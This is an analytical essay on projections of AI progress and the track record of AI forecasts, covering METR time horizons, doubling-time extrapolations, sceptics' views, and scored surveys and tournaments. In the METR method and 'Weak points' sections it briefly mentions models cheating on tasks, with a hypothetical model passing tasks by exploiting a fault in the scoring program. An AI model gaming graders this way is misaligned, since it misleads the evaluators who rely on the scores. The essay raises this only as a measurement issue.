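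## Projections made in 2025 and 2026 from what language models can and cannot do

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same language models. Some measured the length of tasks the models could finish, extended the trend, and predicted that AI would take over AI research in 2027. Others identified an ability the models lacked and concluded that machines able to do most people's jobs were about ten years away or would need a different design.

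### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend forecasts rely mostly on METR's measure of the length of task that a model completes half the time, which METR calls the model's time horizon. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for a model of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks and used human working time as a common scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

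1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools for running code. A program scores the results, and people review suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the length of the task.
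4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons by release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line.

The curve in step 3 has the form

ln(p/(1−p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, h the horizon, and β a number that depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes. At 80% reliability it was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. The odds of success were therefore 1 to 1 at 137 minutes and 4 to 1 at 25, so making a task about 5.5 times shorter quadrupled the odds. Following the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

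On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task.

### Three doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons:

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% |
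|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated a seven-month doubling time and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and got doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Each is a fair average for its period, but they lead to very different forecasts. The next table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

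| Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 25 hours | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | 36 hours | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | 62 hours | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. At 131 days per doubling, starting from 5 hours instead of 66 makes every projected date 16 months later.

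METR published new measurements with longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Astra came out in September, so a working week of 40 hours is close to the middle row of the table.

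The seven-month trend would have been much less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of only about five hours by September 2026. Some of the gap may come from METR's change of task set in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 137 minutes to about three hours.

Forecasts of faster progress also missed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a curve that reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of that year. A commenter in tdo's thread called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would be eight times better within the year. No model improved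 that much in time, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, only a few months later than the curve predicted.

### Weak points in the measurement

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used until November 2026. People had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks in that set, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

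When so few tasks are hard enough, a model's measured horizon can depend greatly on how METR scores cheating. Suppose a model passes 11 of 20 tasks that take people about 16 hours, but passes two of them by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. If METR counts those two as successes, the model's success rate is 55% and its horizon is above 16 hours, but if METR counts them as failures, the rate is 45% and the horizon is below 16 hours.

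A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between GPT-4 and o1, models passed through most of the easier range, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. But this can't explain the rise in time horizon from 40 minutes to 12 hours after o1, a doubling about every 100 days.

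### From a trend to a date

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which grew out of the single scale that Ho and colleagues built, covers more kinds of test than METR's horizon. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 using its own version of the index, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb equates five points with one doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points means one every 111 days. These figures agree with METR's but don't independently confirm them, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's data.

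The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses such trends to forecast when AI will automate programming and then AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened the doubling time in his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

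Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They also say that forecasters strongly disagree about whether the doublings themselves get faster. It's easy to see why the data don't settle this. Suppose one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference that METR could hardly detect. But the series adds up to

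4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months, whereas with steady doubling it grows about a thousandfold.

The group has therefore added other methods, and prefers one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The group estimates how quickly this gain doubles and extends the trend to the speed-up it would expect from an Automated Coder. This avoids choosing a horizon, but the speed-up is hard to measure, and someone still has to decide how large it must be to indicate an Automated Coder.

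### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on alternatives to language models. He thinks language models lack physical understanding and cannot learn from little data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly the amount of data in a large language model's training text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. He wants machines to learn how the world works mainly from video, by predicting what will happen next without predicting every pixel.

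Some of LeCun's claims have turned out to be wrong. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering this correctly, though they may have read about his example. He has also argued that mistakes accumulate as a model writes, so that if each token has a 1% chance of going wrong, an answer of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance of being right. But reasoning models write many thousands of tokens and still solve olympiad problems. His argument assumes that one wrong token ruins the whole answer, whereas these models can notice a mistake and correct it.

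His argument about data has held up better. Waymo's cars drove millions of miles before the company let them run without a safety driver, and in mid-2025 the models tested on Meta's videos of possible and impossible events mostly scored near chance.

Karpathy, whose 2012 essay was too pessimistic about vision, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away. He stressed that language models lack continual learning. A new employee remembers next week what a colleague explained today, but a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so someone has to give it the explanation again. Karpathy also said that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, did not yet work well and had been little help with an unusual program he was writing.

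His view of coding agents was out of date within months. In January 2026 he reported that agents were doing about 80% of his programming, up from about 20% in November. His ten-year projection runs until 2035. GPT-6 Astra scored much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its earlier reasoning was preserved, which suggests that external memory can replace some of what continual learning would do, at least within a single game.

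Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that made the Roomba, argues that robots will not learn to use their hands by watching people on video, because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and developers have no large collection of comparable touch data. In January 2026 he predicted that robot hands in practical use would still be far worse than human ones after 2036. It is much too early to judge that forecast, but robots can fold laundry with simple grippers, so some useful work doesn't require a human sense of touch.

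Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every January. One was that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, probably one that researchers had already published papers about. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, and the transformer paper had appeared in 2017. But this score is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning.

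Gary Marcus, who stresses reliability, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's tasks cover only software. He attributed many of the recent gains to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to larger models. He may well be right, but this isn't a reason to forecast slower progress, because companies can keep adding tools, as they added reasoning after Chollet had correctly argued that scaling would not solve his puzzles.

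METR's data also suggest that reliability is improving. The 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to four hours for Mythos Preview, and METR finds that it grows at about the same pace as the 50% horizon.

In late 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had predicted AlphaGo's win, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The list includes learning almost any new video game within hours, converting written mathematical proofs into a form a program can check, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and the long Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that AI is getting close on the first two, but there is no comparable evidence for the book.

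Many researchers share these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But reasoning models were new at the time, and respondents could have counted them as either a current approach or a new one. The question also didn't cover how long it would take to find whatever is missing.

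### Tidy tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways METR's tasks are easier than a job. A program can score them, they involve no colleagues or rivals, they rarely require economising on a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR had itself listed these differences, and it also points out that its human testers are like new hires, who take longer than someone who already knows the project.

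The best evidence on real work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed tasks that the company's own researchers gave them in 2026:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October 2026, an agent still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning, although its time horizon on METR's tasks was far longer than that. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

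Naam estimates that models are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting benchmark scores into time horizons gives figures 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The exact ratios are uncertain because he had to adjust OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but a large gap would remain even if his estimates were considerably wrong.

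*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, quotes a social media claim from spring 2025 that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job" on most messy mental tasks of over an hour. Marcus and Davis were right to doubt the claim, at least for research work. At OpenAI, success on tasks of two to four hours was still only 23% in March 2026.

But success on real tasks is also rising quickly. If the log-odds keep rising as they did from March to October, the success rates in both rows of the table will reach 90% in early 2028. According to the article on OpenAI's report, employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder tasks, the table understates the progress.

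METR's November 2026 tests also include work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters will probably keep extrapolating from verifiable tasks.

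### AI as an input to AI research

Forecasters who held the inputs assumption used to count mainly chips, money and people as inputs. If AI does part of the research, better models also become an input, and progress could speed itself up.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for this effect and published a report on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of Epoch's index before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October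 2026.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

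This is a large change to base on one report. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% is a guess, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives 1.3 as the bottom of the range for METR's overall judgement. If that is the true speed-up and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI adds only 15%.

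Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the scores rose only about twice as fast. The employees may have overestimated their gains, or other steps in the research may have slowed them down. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR said it saw no sign of serious bottlenecks, but that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. He also notes that the acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models. Outsiders looking at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

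An earlier METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, found much smaller benefits. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. Each AI run had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, and two older models gained nothing. AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements. But these models were weaker than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October, and the experiment covered one narrow problem with few easy gains left after two years of human work.

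Sarma and colleagues suggest that longer forecasts would need revising if AI automated more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that AI is close to that threshold. The forecast that agents will reach 90% on half-day tasks only in early 2028 conflicts with the AI Futures forecast, because such agents would be unlikely to replace whole research teams in 2027. AI Futures could reply that progress will speed up before then. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress himself, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

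### More of the same, or a new idea?

Computing power can probably keep growing for some years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that electricity, chips and data would allow a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth of four times a year from 2023 would produce a run of roughly that size. Whether this growth continues then depends on whether companies keep spending, which can't be predicted from a trend in test scores.

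Recent growth has come partly from companies moving a larger share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which they can do only up to a point. If reinforcement learning took 1% of a training budget, a company could give it half the budget and so multiply it by 50 without spending more. After that, shifting the rest could at most double it. If such shifts caused much of the faster growth since 2024, the pace should fall back unless total budgets grow faster or methods improve faster. Spending may also explain part of the acceleration METR saw at Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it.

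It is harder to judge whether the missing abilities need a new idea, partly because people disagree about what counts as new. Reasoning models used reinforcement learning, which was decades old, but they solved problems that larger conventional models had not. Neither someone who expected only bigger language models nor someone who expected progress to require an entirely different design would have predicted them.

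OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 had come from, and they mostly credited people. Some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another still considered himself better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

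## How large sets of AI forecasts have scored

Bad forecasts are overrepresented among the famous ones, because a sensible forecast that comes true doesn't make much of a story. Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion is famous because it was thirty years too early. Hardly anyone quotes the 1972 survey in which nearly three-quarters of the computer scientists correctly put adult-level machine intelligence more than twenty years away. People also choose which bad forecasts to repeat based on their argument. Those who distrust AI companies quote Minsky, and those who expect rapid progress quote Piet Hut's hundred-year forecast for Go.

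It is fairer to score a whole set of forecasts that people wrote down before the outcome. Several such sets now exist, though their quality varies widely.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

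Forecasts often differed by fifty years, and about a third of them placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Most of the 95 dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could score them. The 15 forecasts whose dates had passed had put AI about as many years away as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

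The paper's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical forecasts, but this came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column labelled "expert authority" recorded how someone had reached a prediction and not who they were. Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks each counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title. Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's actual field:

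| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers are small. The table can't show which group knows the most, because people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

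The collection also draws heavily on a few sources. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals from an edited version and found that 46 came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 were from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The edited version had only three forecasts from the years 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec. The cluster at about twenty years may therefore partly result from counting the opinions of a few social circles many times.

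### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Researchers can score forecasts of narrower abilities much sooner. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The questions covered human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged these forecasts "just right" overall. He counted six milestones that AI had reached earlier than the median forecast and six that were late. He was most impressed by the forecast for high-school history essays. The researchers had expected AI to write them in 2023, and he thought it had begun to write them well that year.

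This verdict depends heavily on how one grades the milestones. Alexander's own table seems to contain eight late milestones, five that AI had not reached and three that it had reached up to a year late. He also lists two milestones, transcribing accented speech and filming a scene from a new angle, as reached in one table and not reached in another. He acknowledges that grading is hard and subjective.

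The choice of median matters even more. Alexander used the years that respondents named. Grace and colleagues had also asked other respondents for the probability of each milestone by fixed dates, which tends to produce later forecasts, and they combined both sets of answers. Their estimate for the history essay was 2026, compared with Alexander's 2023. By their figures, at least eight of the eleven milestones that Alexander's first table counts as reached came early, or at least six without the disputed pair. Only four milestones were overdue in 2023: beating the best players at Angry Birds and at StarCraft, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. On this reading, the researchers of 2016 were somewhat too pessimistic.

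By late 2026, the researchers' largest errors were in mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, in about 2050. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The two contests differ, but a system that can do this would very probably do well at the Putnam too. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in about 2059. AI has now proved important theorems, but the milestone also requires it to choose them, routinely and without help, so people could reasonably disagree about whether AI has reached it.

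The researchers forecast that machines would translate as well as a fluent amateur in 2024, and this seems to have happened roughly on time. Machines still cannot fold laundry as fast as a clothing-store employee, which was forecast for about 2022. The researchers overestimated how hard advanced mathematics would be for machines and underestimated how hard it would be for them to handle cloth, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

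### Medians that move

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the later results. The table shows the dates by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing all human work better and more cheaply, first with the question phrased in terms of tasks, then in terms of occupations.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
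|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents changed their minds much more about AI in general than about the particular things it would do. The dates for the 32 milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

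The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the year's news did. In 2023, people asked to name the year when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues average the two.

Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 medians and none later. This was partly inevitable, since he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median was 2024. But for eight of the nine, respondents had given AI less than a 10% chance of succeeding so soon. They did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. The judges ruled that ChatGPT had reached five milestones within three months of the survey. Respondents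 had expected these to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. The median shift in respondents' forecasts between 2016 and 2022 was three years. It would have been six years if they always said "six years from now", and zero if they had a firm date in mind and learned nothing new.

More elaborate methods have also produced unstable dates. On Metaculus, the forecast for a fairly weak definition of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and fell sharply in April 2022. Many users attributed that fall to Google's PaLM, which mostly confirmed trends they already knew about. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a detailed model that compared the computing power needed for AI with that of the human brain. Her median forecast was 2052 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.

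Forecasters should revise their forecasts as they learn more, but if they make good use of what they already know, they should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The revisions of 2022 and 2023 mostly moved the predicted date earlier, which suggests that forecasters had previously given too little weight to rapid progress, or that they then overreacted to a few impressive models.

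### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. The questions had time horizons of six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

The forecasts showed no overall bias towards over- or underestimation because errors in different categories offset one another. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers, and slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies. This might mean that AI was improving faster on tests than in its wider effects, but Prieto doubts that all the questions were relevant. Some were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations,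 and others were about the number of new papers over six months, which depends on conference deadlines.

Prieto measured accuracy with a log score, which is the logarithm of

probability density given to the actual result ÷ density if every result in the range were equally likely

A forecast that scores zero is no better than one that treats every result as equally likely. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the AI forecasts scored below zero. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them.

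Forecasts were not noticeably less accurate on questions due in about two years than on those due within a year. Accuracy also did not improve with more forecasters, but every question had at least 25.

### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants, about half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Two of the starting scores changed while the survey was open because OpenAI announced o3.

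| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
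| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were good by the standards of earlier years, but the FrontierMath result makes them look more accurate than they were. Before o3, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above it. These errors nearly cancelled out in the final median.

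The SWE-bench forecast was only seven points too high, but in log-odds the median forecaster expected about twice as much progress beyond o3's score as occurred. On Cybench, the median forecaster expected about half as much progress as occurred. Epoch AI suggests that some participants ignored the existing trend on Cybench, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

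Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench contained it, so people had been slightly too cautious. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, partly because the survey had given participants an outdated starting figure. The companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many participants also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it rose nearly fivefold from that level.

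So even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would soon pay for it. Participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's two panels

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Here too, the institute found that people who had forecast these accurately and people who had forecast them badly did not differ consistently in their views about long-term risks.

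Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

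The forecasters who underestimated AI were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about new technology therefore does not explain why they underestimated AI.

The institute's newer panel focuses on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts disagree widely and that most of their forecasts are far more conservative than company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

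The panel doesn't have a track record yet, but one of its forecasts may already have been settled. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about a 6% chance each year, since 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.4. If mathematicians accept the 2026 proofs about Navier–Stokes or the Riemann Hypothesis, the event happened in the first year. One unlikely event among many questions is weak evidence about the panel's accuracy, but researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had also estimated that AI was about 27 years from solving such problems.

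### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra publishes her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For 2025, she overestimated progress on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, and expected AI companies' revenue rate to reach only about $17 billion. In January 2026, she picked five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed these forecasts in August with help from two AI models.

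| Task | Her forecast | Her view on 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Make a simple two-hour story game | 80% | Probably possible |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | On track |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Write a paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal | 20% | Done "in spirit" |
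| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | Not yet, but possible by December |
| Match a top player's results at Slay the Spire 2, a card game | 20% | Not yet |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text game | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far off |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The table is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because she had expected about five successes by December and had three or four by August, counting the doubtful ones. Even the final tally will be limited evidence of her skill, since a forecaster whose 80% estimates are exactly right will still see three or fewer successes out of five about a quarter of the time.

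The mathematics paper is another case where the score depends heavily on how the forecast is judged. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. She counted the milestone as met because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast.

Her forecast of METR's time horizon is easier to check. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The horizon reported in November was a working week, which is close to that upper figure, so progress was faster than she expected but within the range she allowed for.

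### What the better forecasts had in common

Forecasts for the next year have mostly been more useful than predicted dates for human-level AI, which have moved by more than a decade in a single year. There is much less evidence about forecasts for the periods in between. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts two years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts one year ahead. Researchers' 2016 forecasts for AI milestones, most of which they expected within ten years, ranged from almost exactly right to more than twenty years too late. The only evidence about forecasts several decades ahead comes from the 1972 survey and a few early predictions that failed.

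Forecasts also seem to be more accurate when a benchmark has an established trend. Steinhardt's forecasters guessed far too low on MATH when its best score was near zero, but did reasonably well a year later. The first FrontierMath forecasts were also too low, until o3 gave people a second score to work from. Cybench is an exception. Its score was already 35%, yet the forecast was still 20 points too low, perhaps because some people did not use the existing trend.

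Forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern. Such effects outside the laboratory may be harder to forecast than test scores, because they depend on what customers, voters and companies decide. But each survey had only one or two questions of this kind, too few to show whether these effects are generally harder to predict or whether 2025 was an unusual year for revenue.

The five benchmark forecasts for 2025 also provide less evidence than five independent forecasts would, because benchmark scores tend to rise together. The participants differed from those in earlier tournaments, and many already expected rapid progress. Such people would do well in a fast year even without forecasting skill. To separate skill from outlook, researchers need to follow the same people through fast and slow years. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to question its panel every month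 until 2028.
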